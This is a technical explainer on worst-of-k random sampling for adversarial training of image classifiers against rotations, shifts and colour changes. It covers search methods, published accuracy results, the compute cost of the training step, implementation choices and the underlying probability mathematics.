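# Worst-of-k random sampling in adversarial training against image transformations

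## The problem: finding the worst rotation, shift or colour change for each image

Worst-of-k training is a method for making image classifiers robust to changes described by a few numbers, such as a rotation, a shift, a change of hue or fog of a given thickness. Each time an image comes up in training, the program draws k random settings of the change, runs the classifier on the k altered copies, and updates the classifier on the copy with the highest loss. This is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs selected to make it fail.

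A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed set. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes training as minimizing a loss function, which compares the classifier's output with the correct label. The usual loss for images is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples.

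### The perturbation set

A parametric transformation is a change to an image that a few numbers control. The standard example has three: an angle θ and two shifts, δu across and δv down. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, rotate the image around its centre and then shift it, so that the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

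With an angle of 30 degrees and a shift of 3 pixels across, a pixel 10 places to the right of the centre moves to (11.66, 5). That position falls between pixels, so the program computes the new image by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. It uses black to fill the areas that the rotation leaves empty. A change of hue needs only one number, which sets how far the colours turn around the colour wheel.

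The perturbation set is the range of parameter values that the model should withstand. For CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, roughly a tenth of the image's width. This set is a box, meaning that each parameter has its own limits, so the full rotation can occur together with both full shifts. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) uses a six-parameter box that adds a shear of up to 20 degrees and separate horizontal and vertical scaling between 0.6 and 1.4.

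Setting the limits of the box requires a judgement about human perception, because each image's label has to stay correct throughout the box. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, suggest finding by experiment the range of angles over which people still label the images about as quickly as they label the unrotated ones. However, the images in a dataset are not all upright to begin with, and a photograph already tilted by 10 degrees can end up 40 degrees off after a rotation of 30. A search over the box therefore covers more than the range of poses the designer intended, and Yang and colleagues treat the resulting objective as an upper bound on the one they would like to minimize.

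Most earlier work on adversarial examples used a perturbation set that lets every pixel change by a small amount. On a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, that leaves 3,072 numbers free instead of three. A slight rotation usually lies far outside such a set, because it changes many pixel values by a large amount even when a person hardly notices it. Engstrom and colleagues found that classifiers trained against small pixel changes were no more robust to rotations and shifts than ordinary ones.

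### The training objective

Barbany Mayor and Yang and colleagues both write the goal of training as a min-max problem. In a common notation, with t for one setting of the parameters and S for the perturbation set, it reads

$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{t\in S}\ \mathcal{L}\big(W,\,T(x;t),\,y\big)\right].$$

The innermost term is the loss of a classifier with weights W on the transformed image T(x; t), whose correct label is y. The inner maximization is the search for the setting t in S that gives the highest loss for that image. 𝔼 averages these highest losses over the images in the data. The outer minimization is the search for the weights that make this average as small as possible.

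Because the maximum is inside the average, each image has its own worst setting. One photograph may fail at a tilt of 25 degrees and another at a shift of 2 pixels. The worst setting also changes with the weights W, so the training program has to search for it again every time an image comes up. Random augmentation, the older practice of training on one random transformation per image, replaces the maximum with an average over S. A classifier that fails at one setting in a hundred for every image has an average error of only 1%, but a worst-case error of 100%.

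The setting with the highest loss does not always cause a misclassification, even when another setting does. Suppose that at one setting the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other labels. It classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 0.80. At another setting it gives the correct label 0.48 and a single wrong label 0.52, so it misclassifies the image, but with a loss of only 0.73. Barbany Mayor therefore ranks any setting that causes a misclassification above every setting that does not, and uses the loss to break ties. Engstrom and colleagues instead train on the setting with the highest loss.

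### Three ways to search

Engstrom and colleagues compared how well three methods solve the inner maximization, and published the final account in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019).

One method is a gradient search, which starts from a random angle and random horizontal and vertical shifts. At each step, it computes how the loss would change with each of these three values and moves them slightly in the direction that increases the loss, keeping each within its allowed range. This is possible because the rotation and the interpolation are both differentiable. The search takes 200 steps, each one hundredth of the parameter's range. It requires full access to the classifier's internals to compute the gradients.

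A grid search tries every combination in a fixed list. With five equally spaced values for each shift and 31 for the angle, the list has 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 entries. On CIFAR-10, the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart and the angles are 2 degrees apart.

The remaining method draws k settings independently and uniformly from the box and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Like the grid, it needs only the classifier's outputs. With k = 1 it applies a single random transformation, and as k grows it comes closer to an exhaustive search.

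The name worst-of-k comes from this line of work. An earlier, shorter workshop paper by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, with the same main title as the 2017 paper, has only the gradient and grid searches. An appendix to an early version of the 2017 paper then introduced a "worst of k" adversary, but estimated its strength from grid results, counting an image as a failure when at least 1/k of the grid points fooled the classifier. Figures from that appendix, such as 35.36% for CIFAR-10 at k = 10, are not comparable with later figures, which come from actual random draws.

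Four measures of accuracy follow from these searches:

- natural accuracy is the share of untransformed test images that the classifier labels correctly;
- random accuracy is the same share when each test image has received one random transformation;
- worst-of-k accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under the worst of k random draws;
- grid accuracy is the share that it labels correctly at every point of a fixed grid over the perturbation set.

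Worst-of-k and grid accuracy can both overstate robustness, because either search can miss a transformation that the model gets wrong. Yang and colleagues tested how much the gaps in their 775-point grid matter by running a 7,500-point grid on some of their models. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the coarser grid is a fair approximation of the true worst case. Grid accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, because the grid includes the untransformed image, but accuracy on random transformations can. For example, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues trained with random augmentation scored 90.25% on untransformed images and 91.09% on randomly transformed ones.

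### Results on ordinary classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues ran the searches on classifiers without any special defence, for CIFAR-10, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 2019 version gives these accuracies:

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
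| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid, 775 points | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, taking the worst of ten random transformations lowered accuracy far more than 200 steps of gradient search did. The ten draws removed 72 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 90 for the grid search. They removed 28 of the grid's 45 points on ImageNet and only 26 of its 73 on MNIST. Ten draws are therefore a strong search on CIFAR-10 and a rather weak one on MNIST, although they beat the gradient search on all three datasets.

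The gradient search lowered accuracy hardly more than a single random transformation did, which left the same CIFAR-10 classifier at about 61% and the ImageNet one at about 63%. These results hardly support Engstrom and colleagues' description of the gradient search as better than random choice. The description does fit the MNIST classifier in the workshop paper, whose accuracy was 81.88% under a random transformation, 63.78% under the gradient search and 0.01% under a grid search.

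Engstrom and colleagues found that the collapse under the grid was not caused by rotations and shifts pushing part of the image out of the frame. They tested this by surrounding each CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image with a black border before transforming it, so that nothing was lost. Complete unfamiliarity with such changes doesn't explain the collapse either, because ordinary CIFAR-10 training already includes random shifts of up to 4 pixels, and ordinary ImageNet training includes random crops. The crops raised grid accuracy on ImageNet from 17% to 31%.

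Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in their own classifiers, averaging results over five training runs. Natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.11% and grid accuracy was 9.52%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures were 95.48% and 18.85%. Engstrom and colleagues reported a lower CIFAR-10 grid accuracy, 2.80%, with a grid of the same size, so the exact level appears to depend on details of the classifier and its training. Yang and colleagues also confirmed that a grid finds more failures than the gradient search.

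### Why the gradient search fails

A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current setting. To see how the loss varies across other settings, Engstrom and colleagues plotted it against rotation and shift for a few random images. The surfaces were full of local maxima with low values. A search that follows the gradient to one of these maxima stops there, often at a setting where the classifier is still right. The MNIST surfaces had fewer local maxima but large flat regions, where the slope is close to zero and gives the search no direction.

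They also recorded which angles fooled the classifier for 50 random images from each dataset. The failing angles did not form one continuous range. The classifier may fail on an image at one angle, succeed at a slightly larger one and fail again beyond that, so a search that starts at an angle the classifier handles correctly has to pass through angles with lower loss before it can reach the next failure.

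Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also found many widely separated local maxima in the loss for small pixel changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But these maxima had very similar loss values, so it matters little which one a gradient search reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the spatial case is hard because it has so few parameters. This is plausible, because a search over thousands of parameters can usually still find a direction that increases the loss, while a search over three can easily get stuck at a low peak.

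Random sampling does not use the slope of the loss. Each draw is independent, so a failing region is no harder to hit when it is isolated. The chance of hitting one depends on how much of the box the failing settings fill. For most images they fill less than half of it, which is why accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays near 61% under random transformations but is close to zero under grid search.

### Why not use the grid in training

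The grid is the obvious choice for testing because the classifier's weights no longer change, so the tester has to search it only once. For CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, trying 775 settings on each image takes 7.75 million runs of the classifier.

The weights change after every batch during training, so an angle that was once the worst for an image may later be harmless. The CIFAR-10 training runs of Yang and colleagues consist of 80,000 updates on 64 images each, or 5.12 million image visits. A grid search at every visit would take almost four billion runs of the classifier, about 500 times as many as the test. Engstrom and colleagues state that grid search multiplies training time by roughly the number of grid points, which can easily be 100 or 1,000. Each added parameter multiplies the number of grid points. Rotation alone needs 31 points and two shifts raise that to 775, while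 the six-parameter box of Barbany Mayor would need 15,625 points with only five values per parameter. Barbany Mayor therefore uses grid search only to test models.

Engstrom and colleagues also ruled out gradient search for training, because it had performed poorly when used to test classifiers. That inference is open to doubt, since Yang and colleagues later trained robust classifiers with five gradient steps per image. Engstrom and colleagues instead trained on the worst of ten random draws, which they call a coarse approximation to the full search. This took roughly six times as long as ordinary training.

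## The training step and what it costs

Worst-of-k training changes how the program prepares each batch and leaves the weight update itself as it was. Two terms are needed to describe it. A forward pass runs the classifier on an image and gives its output and loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to every weight. For a batch of n images, one training step goes as follows:

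1. For each image, draw k parameter settings independently and uniformly from the perturbation set.
2. Apply each setting to the image, which gives k transformed copies per image and nk copies in all.
3. Run a forward pass on every copy and record its loss. This is the selection pass, and it runs with gradient storage switched off, so the program does not keep the intermediate values that a backward pass would need.
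4. For each image, keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the others.
5. Run a forward pass on the n remaining copies, this time with gradient storage on, and average their losses.
6. Run the backward pass on this average and update the weights.

With 64 images and k = 10, the program scores 640 copies and learns from 64 of them.

### Why one copy is enough for the update

The training objective contains a maximum over copies, and it may seem that its gradient should involve all of them. Suppose an image has four copies with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7. A small enough change in the weights shifts all four losses slightly, but the fourth remains the largest. Close to the current weights, the maximum and the fourth loss are therefore the same function and have the same gradient. If i* is the number of the copy with the highest loss, then

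$$\nabla_W \max_{i\le k}\mathcal{L}\big(W,T(x;t_i),y\big)=\nabla_W\,\mathcal{L}\big(W,T(x;t_{i^*}),y\big).$$

*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) bases the same training step on this identity, although its main aim is higher accuracy on untransformed images. The identity can fail when two copies tie exactly for the highest loss, in which case the program uses either one. Exact ties are rare except among copies with practically zero loss, and those barely change the weights.

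The program needs the gradient only with respect to the weights, not the angle or the shift. The transformation can therefore be any code that turns one image into another, including code with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression.

### Counting the passes

Let a forward pass on one image cost one unit and a backward pass r units. An ordinary training step costs 1 + r per image. Worst-of-k training costs k units for the selection pass and then 1 + r for the chosen copy, so it is slower by a factor of

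$$\frac{k+1+r}{1+r}.$$

A program that saves the intermediate values of the chosen copy during the selection pass can skip step 5. The factor is then (k + r)/(1 + r).

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, calculated r by counting arithmetic operations. In most layers, the backward pass does two calculations, each as large as the forward one. One computes the gradient for the layer's weights, and the other passes the gradient back to the previous layer. The first layer needs only the gradient for its weights, so its ratio is 1. The ratio for whole networks ranges from 1 to 3, and it is close to 2 for deep convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. In separate measurements, Epoch AI also judged a ratio of 2 very likely for its setup, after correcting errors in the software that counted the operations.

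| Slowdown against ordinary training | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10, saved values reused | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| k = 10, chosen copy run again | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 775-point grid, saved values reused | 388 | 259 |
| 775-point grid, chosen copy run again | 388.5 | 259.3 |

Engstrom and colleagues estimate that training with ten draws takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training. Their footnote counts ten forward passes and one backward pass, against one of each in ordinary training, which gives a factor of 11/2, or 5.5, if both kinds of pass take the same time. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass (r = 2), the factor is about four. Their estimate for grid search, a factor close to the number of grid points, is further off, because the same count from the footnote gives 388 for 775 points. With r = 2, a training run that normally takes one day would take about four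 days with ten draws and more than eight months with the grid.

Each extra draw adds 1/(1 + r) of the computation in an ordinary step, or a third when r = 2. Training on all k copies and averaging their losses would take k times as much computation as ordinary training, because every copy would need its own backward pass. Gong and colleagues point out this advantage of the maximum over the average. They also describe their method's overhead as slight, but with the four copies per image that they used on ImageNet, a step takes 2.3 times as much computation as an ordinary one. To save computation, they applied the method on ImageNet only to already trained models, for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) or fewer.

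### Image processing and memory

The count leaves out the work of making the copies. If one transformation takes c units, the selection pass takes k(1 + c) instead of k. For a rotation on a graphics processor, c is very small, because interpolating a CIFAR-10 image takes tens of thousands of operations, while a forward pass through ResNet-32, the network that Yang and colleagues trained, takes tens of millions. But many training programs transform images on the computer's main processor, and the graphics processor may have to wait for ten times as many images as usual. Elaborate effects such as simulated snow can also be slow. With c = 0.5 and r = 2, ten draws make training six times slower instead of 4.3.

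Barbany Mayor compared versions of an evolution strategy, a search that draws each new setting near the worst one found so far for that image. His timings provide a rough check on the count. Training took roughly five times as long with 50 forward passes per image as with 10. The formula gives a factor of 4.1 for r = 2, and the factor approaches five as the forward passes and transformations take up a larger share of the step's time.

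The selection pass can use less memory per copy than ordinary training, which has to hold every layer's intermediate values until the backward pass has used them. The selection pass can drop each layer's values once later layers no longer need them, and it can score the copies in smaller groups if they don't all fit. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 640 CIFAR-10 copies take up about 8 megabytes, but ten copies each of 256 ImageNet photographs (299 by 299 pixels) take up 2.7 gigabytes, which is a good reason to make and score them in groups.

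Skipping step 5 gives up much of this saving. The program cannot select which copy to keep until it has computed all the losses, so it must also store intermediate values for the copies it will reject. If it scores all nk copies as one batch with gradient storage on, takes the maximum for each image and calls the backward pass, standard software normally runs backward through the whole batch, with zeros for the rejected copies. This makes training k times slower and removes the advantage over averaging.

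*A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) discusses the same trade-off in Selective Backprop, a related method that scores a batch of images and trains mainly on those with high loss. It describes reusing the saved values as ideal but runs the selected images again. It gives the compute for scoring M images and training on m of them as M/3 + m ordinary steps. For M = 10 and m = 1, this is 4.3 steps, which matches the table.

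### Making the selection pass cheaper

With k = 10 and r = 2, the selection pass accounts for 10 of the 13 units in a step, so it is the obvious part to speed up. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019), the original paper on Selective Backprop, also found that the selection pass was the largest remaining part of training time once the method had cut the number of backward passes.

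The paper's main remedy is to score images only every few epochs and use the old losses in between. This typically reduced the computation considerably without hurting final accuracy. Worst-of-k training could similarly store the worst setting found for each image and train on it for several epochs. Searching every second epoch would reduce the slowdown for ten draws from 4.3 to 2.7. However, the stored setting may soon stop being the worst, because training on one angle directly lowers the loss at that angle. An image that is hard to classify, by contrast, tends to stay hard for a while.

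Barbany Mayor's evolution strategy partly tests this idea, because it stores the worst setting for each image and starts the next epoch's search there. On MNIST, with ten forward passes per image, it reached a grid accuracy of 86.24%, compared with 87.16% for ten independent draws. Storing the setting gave no advantage here. However, the strategy still searched at every visit, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the search were skipped.

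Lower numerical precision looks more promising. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* reports that the Selective Backprop paper suggests it for the selection pass, and also proposes running that pass on cheaper chips built only for forward passes. Worst-of-k training needs only the order of the k losses, so rounding errors are likely to change the winner only when the top two losses are nearly equal, and then the wrong choice matters little. If lower precision halved the time for a selection pass, the slowdown for ten draws would be a factor of 2.7.

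Scoring smaller images would save more. Halving the width and height cuts the work in a convolutional network to about a quarter, which would reduce the slowdown to a factor of 1.8. But a classifier may fail at different angles on a shrunken image than on the original, and a shift of one pixel becomes half a pixel. Engstrom, Yang, Gong and Barbany Mayor don't report testing either shortcut for choosing among transformed copies, so the figures of 2.7 and 1.8 are only calculations.

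### Choices the algorithm leaves open

Step 4 could instead follow Barbany Mayor's ordering, which puts misclassified copies first. How often this rule picks a different copy than choosing the highest loss would depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, the model gives the right label a probability of at least 0.1 on a correctly classified copy, so the loss is at most 2.3. On a misclassified copy, that probability is at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.69. The rules can therefore disagree only when the highest loss is between 0.69 and 2.3. With 1,000 classes, the upper limit rises to 6.9, which leaves more room for disagreement.

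Barbany Mayor did not test his rule against simply choosing the copy with the highest loss. After training with ten draws, his MNIST models have a grid accuracy of 87.16%, compared with 97.32% for those of Engstrom and colleagues, but he also used a different network, so the gap is weak evidence against his rule. Choosing the highest loss has the better theoretical basis, because the identity for the gradient of the maximum applies only to that copy.

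Yang and colleagues draw k settings separately for each image, as do Gong and colleagues. Drawing k settings once and sharing them across the batch would give the same gradient on average, since each image would still receive k uniform draws, but the gradient would vary more from batch to batch. With k = 10 and a batch of 64, separate draws cover 640 settings, while shared draws cover only ten. If none of those ten is a steep tilt to the left, no image in that batch is tested on one. Sharing draws saves almost no computation, so there is little reason to do it.

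Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using a mean and a variance. In training mode, the layer computes these from the current batch and also updates a running average of them. In evaluation mode, it uses the running averages instead. If the selection pass runs in training mode, the loss of each copy depends partly on which other copies are in the batch. The running averages, which the finished model uses, also then include ten randomly transformed copies for every one that the model trains on. Evaluation mode avoids both effects, but it scores the copies with a slightly different mean and variance from those used in the update, and early in training the running averages lag behind the weights.

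Engstrom, Yang and their colleagues do not say whether batch normalization runs in training or evaluation mode during the selection pass. Gong and colleagues mention batch normalization only for EfficientNet, a family of large networks, where they froze the parameters of these layers during fine-tuning. A reasonable compromise is to use the batch's own mean and variance in the selection pass without updating the running averages, though these papers include no comparison of this or the other options.

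When Gong and colleagues train a model from scratch, they use ordinary augmentation for the first five epochs before switching to the worst copy. This is presumably because an untrained ten-class classifier gives every label a probability of around 0.1, so all copies have a loss near 2.3 and the highest loss is a poor guide to which transformation is hard. They report no run without this warm-up, and it saves little time, since it covers only five of the 200 epochs in their CIFAR-10 training. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) describes a method that selects high-loss images but returns to whole batches for the last epochs, which improved results. The return to whole batches was meant to ensure that no image goes unused. Worst-of-k training doesn't have this problem because it trains on some copy of every image.

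### Untransformed images in the batch

The perturbation set includes the setting that leaves the image unchanged, but a uniform draw from a continuous range almost never produces it. A model trained only on random draws therefore sees almost no images free of interpolation blur and black corners. One remedy is to add the untransformed image as an extra candidate in the selection pass. This requires one more forward pass and guarantees that the training loss is never lower than the loss on the original image, though the model still trains on the original only when it is the worst candidate.

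A stronger remedy is to train on both the untransformed image and its worst copy every time. Yang and colleagues compared these mixed batches with batches of only transformed images, using ten draws. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Transformed only: natural | Transformed only: grid | Mixed: natural | Mixed: grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 93.44% | 68.14% |
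| CIFAR-100 | 68.79% | 38.21% | 73.03% | 35.93% |
| SVHN | 96.03% | 90.35% | 96.56% | 88.83% |

Mixing raised natural accuracy and lowered grid accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose by 1.7 points and grid accuracy fell by 3.0; on CIFAR-100, the gain was 4.2 points and the loss was 2.3. These differences are several times larger than the standard errors. Mixing also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy on the 7,500-point grid, from 68.28% for models trained on transformed images alone to 65.69% for the mixed ones.

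Mixed batches beat ordinary training on natural accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, though part of that gain may come from extra computation. With 64 original images per update, a mixed batch trains on 128 images, while an unmixed batch trains on 64. Yang and colleagues also tried 128 original images per update for training without a consistency penalty and reported the better of the two results. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't rule out an effect from the extra computation. Measured in forward passes, mixing raises the slowdown for ten draws from a factor of 4.3 to 5.3.

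Yang and colleagues also mapped the angles at which these models failed on 100 random CIFAR-10 images. The failing angles were more fragmented after training on mixed batches than after training on transformed images alone.

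## What k random draws can find: the mathematics

The failure fraction p of an image is the share of the perturbation set that the current model misclassifies. One uniform draw lands on a failing setting with probability p and misses with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Failure fraction | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
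|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 89.3% | 98.8% | almost 100% | 14 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)^k = 0.05, which gives k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For small p this is close to 3/p. The result depends only on the total size of the failing region, not its shape.

The program makes new draws every time an image comes up in training, so later draws can hit a failing region that earlier ones missed. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Yang and colleagues, each of the 50,000 training images comes up about 102 times. If an image's failure fraction stayed at 1% throughout, ten draws per visit would hit the failing region on about ten visits, and one draw per visit would hit it on about one.

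### How close the selected draw comes to the maximum

Suppose the program made one extra draw after selecting the worst of k. Without ties, each of the k + 1 draws is equally likely to have the highest loss, so the extra draw has a higher loss than the selected one with probability 1/(k + 1); ties can only lower this probability. It is also the average share of the perturbation set with a higher loss than the selected draw. Without ties, that share is 9.1% for 10 draws, 4.8% for 20 and 1.0% for 100.

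Single visits vary a good deal around this average. With ten draws, all ten miss the worst fifth of the set on 10.7% of visits, and more than a fifth of the set is then worse than the selected draw.

A high rank does not guarantee a high loss. If an image has a loss of 5 on 5% of the transformation set and 0.1 everywhere else, ten random draws will all miss that 5% on about 60% of visits, and the selected copy will then have a loss of 0.1.

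To see what an extra draw adds to the loss, let F(x) be the share of the perturbation set with a loss of at most x. The highest of k losses is at most x only if all k are, which has probability F(x)^k. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under its probability of exceeding x, so the expected highest loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_k]=\int_0^\infty \big(1-F(x)^k\big)\,dx.$$

Subtracting this from the same expression for k + 1 gives the gain from one more draw:

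$$\mathbb{E}[M_{k+1}]-\mathbb{E}[M_k]=\int_0^\infty F(x)^k\big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx.$$

Each additional draw multiplies the integrand by F(x), which is at most 1, so the gain shrinks. Every draw takes the same amount of compute, but for the image with losses of 0.1 and 5, the second draw adds 0.23 to the expected highest loss, the 11th adds 0.15 and the 101st adds 0.0015.

The gains shrink much more slowly when failures are rare. If the bad region filled only 0.1% of the set, the second draw would add 0.005, and the 101st would still add about nine tenths of that. A loss that hardly rises with k is therefore poor evidence that the search has reached the maximum, because k may be far too small to find the remaining failures.

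### Failing regions that are narrow in several parameters

The number of parameters affects the search only through p. Suppose the failing region is a box that covers a fraction w of the range of each of d parameters. Its share of the set is then w^d, and a 95% chance of a hit takes roughly 3/w^d draws. With w = 1/5, that means:

- 14 draws for one parameter;
- 74 for two;
- 373 for three;
- about 46,800 for six.

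For the usual rotations and shifts, a fifth of each range is 12 degrees for the rotation and 1.2 pixels for each shift. At least one of ten draws lands in a region of this size only 7.7% of the time, even though the region is not especially narrow.

Only the parameters along which the failing region is narrow count towards d. For example, if a model fails on an image at every steep tilt to the left, regardless of the shift, the failing region fills a fifth of the set, and 14 draws are enough even with six parameters.

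The shape of the failing region also determines whether a grid or an equal number of random draws searches better. A failing band 1 degree wide that extends across all shifts has an even chance of falling between the 2-degree steps of the 775-point grid, whereas 775 random draws would almost certainly hit it. The grid is better at finding a compact region. A region 2 degrees wide and 1.5 pixels across in both shifts always contains a grid point, but it fills only 0.2% of the set, so 775 random draws miss it about 20% of the time.

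### Images do not all fail equally often

Random accuracy is the average of 1 − p over the test images. If every image had the same failure fraction, worst-of-10 accuracy would simply be random accuracy raised to the tenth power. The results of Engstrom and colleagues are far from this:

| Model | Random accuracy | Worst-of-10 if all images failed equally often | Measured worst-of-10 | Grid accuracy |
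|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 60.93% | 0.7% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.92% | 38.6% | 79.92% | 58.90% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 63.39% | 1.0% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 68.60% | 2.3% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

The gap arises because some images fail at more settings than others. If two images each fail at 40% of settings, random accuracy is 60% and each image survives ten draws with probability 0.6%. If instead one never fails and the other fails at 80% of settings, random accuracy is still 60%, but worst-of-10 accuracy is 50% because the first image always survives. In general, if an image fails at a fraction p of settings, the average of (1 − p)^10 over images is at least the tenth power of the average of 1 − p, with equality only when all images have the same p.

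The measurements for the undefended CIFAR-10 model roughly fit a split in which 3% of images never fail, 21% fail at 2% of settings, and 76% fail at 51%. This split gives a random accuracy of 60.8% and a worst-of-10 accuracy of 20.2%. Many other splits would also fit, but at least 17.8% of the images must have a failure fraction of 30% or less, even though the average failure fraction is 39%. This is because an image that fails at more than 30% of settings survives ten draws with a probability below 2.8%.

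Random augmentation leaves a different pattern. Its grid accuracy is 58.90%, so nearly all the failures belong to the remaining 41.10% of images, whose average failure fraction is then about 22%. If all of these images had that fraction, worst-of-10 accuracy would be only 62.3%. The measured figure is 79.92%, so the failure fraction must vary widely across them. Some fail almost everywhere, including the 10% or so that the model gets wrong without any transformation, while others fail only in small regions.

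Engstrom and colleagues also counted the grid points at which each image failed. Most images failed at only a few, but a significant minority failed at 20% or more, including about one in ten correctly classified MNIST images.

As a result, ten draws are a weaker search on a more robust model. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, they succeeded on 82% of the images where the grid did, but on the augmented model this share was only 49%. On ImageNet, where augmentation barely raised grid accuracy, the share hardly changed, from 76% to 74%. Training probably removes large failing regions sooner than small ones, because random draws hit the large ones more often. The same number of draws is then likely to miss the remaining regions, both in further training and in a test.

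### What training optimizes at a finite k

With finitely many draws, the program does not minimize the highest loss over the perturbation set. It minimizes the expected highest loss among k draws, which is a weighted average over the whole set. To find the weights, rank each setting by its loss quantile u, the share of the set with a loss no higher than its own. The best case has u near 0 and the worst has u = 1. The quantile of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so the highest of k quantiles is at most u with probability u^k. Its density is the derivative of that, k u^(k−1), and

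$$\mathbb{E}[M_k]=\int_0^1 k\,u^{k-1}\,q(u)\,du,$$

where q(u) is the loss at quantile u. With k = 1 every setting has a weight of 1. With k = 10 the weight is 10 at the worst setting and 0.02 at the median one.

Statisticians call this quantity an extremile. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, list it among several averages that give higher losses at least as much weight as lower ones. The same algebra applies here, though their losses come from different training examples rather than different transformations of one image. *Multivariate M-extremiles* (2026) points out that an extremile depends on both the rank and the size of extreme values, while a quantile ignores how large the values beyond it are.

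The total weight on the worst fraction p of the set is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the first table also shows how training weight is distributed across the settings. With ten draws, the worst 5% of settings get 40% of the weight, the worst 20% get 89%, and the milder half get only 0.1%.

The closest standard alternative is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, also called the superquantile. It is the plain average over the worst share ρ of settings, with no weight on the rest. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, describes it as covering the full range from the ordinary average (ρ = 1) to the worst case (ρ = 0). The objectives can differ considerably for the same image. Suppose its loss is 0.1 on 90% of the set, 2 on another 9% and 5 on the last 1%:

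| Objective | Value |
|---|---|
| Average, as in random augmentation | 0.32 |
| Expected worst of 10 draws | 1.62 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 2.30 |
| Expected worst of 100 draws | 3.90 |
| True maximum | 5.00 |

A program estimating the CVaR of the worst 10% from ten draws would use only the single worst draw, since that is the top tenth. Its update would be the same as in worst-of-10 training, with an expected loss of 1.62 instead of the intended 2.30. Mehta and colleagues analyse this kind of bias for objectives that weight training examples by rank. In their setting, a batch of one example turns any such objective into the plain average, and only a batch containing the whole dataset is sure to remove the bias.

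Worst-of-k training avoids the problem if the goal is to minimize the expected highest loss among k random draws. The highest loss in a fresh set of k draws has that expectation by definition, so each training step follows an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient. In this sense, k sets the objective as well as the amount of searching. Raising k from 10 to 100 gives rarer failures more weight in the objective.

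Unlike the true maximum, the finite-k objective also depends on how the program draws its settings. If zoom ranges from 0.6 to 1.4, uniform draws shrink the image half the time. Draws that are uniform on a logarithmic scale shrink it 60% of the time, which puts more weight on failures at small sizes. Often nobody knows how frequent each change will be in use. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this in testing by estimating risk conservatively when the distribution of perturbations is unknown.

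### MaxUp's gradient penalty

Gong and colleagues prove what the expected worst of k does to a loss when the transformation is a small amount of random noise on every input value. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independent and equally strong in every direction. If the loss is twice differentiable in the input x, their Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k}\mathcal{L}(x+z_i)\Big]=\mathcal{L}(x)+c_{k,\sigma}\,\big\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\big\|_2+O(\sigma^2).$$

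Here z_i is the noise in copy i, and the gradient ∇_x lists how fast the loss changes with each input value. Its length measures how steep the loss is around the image. Training therefore penalizes steepness, with a strength c proportional to σ√(log k).

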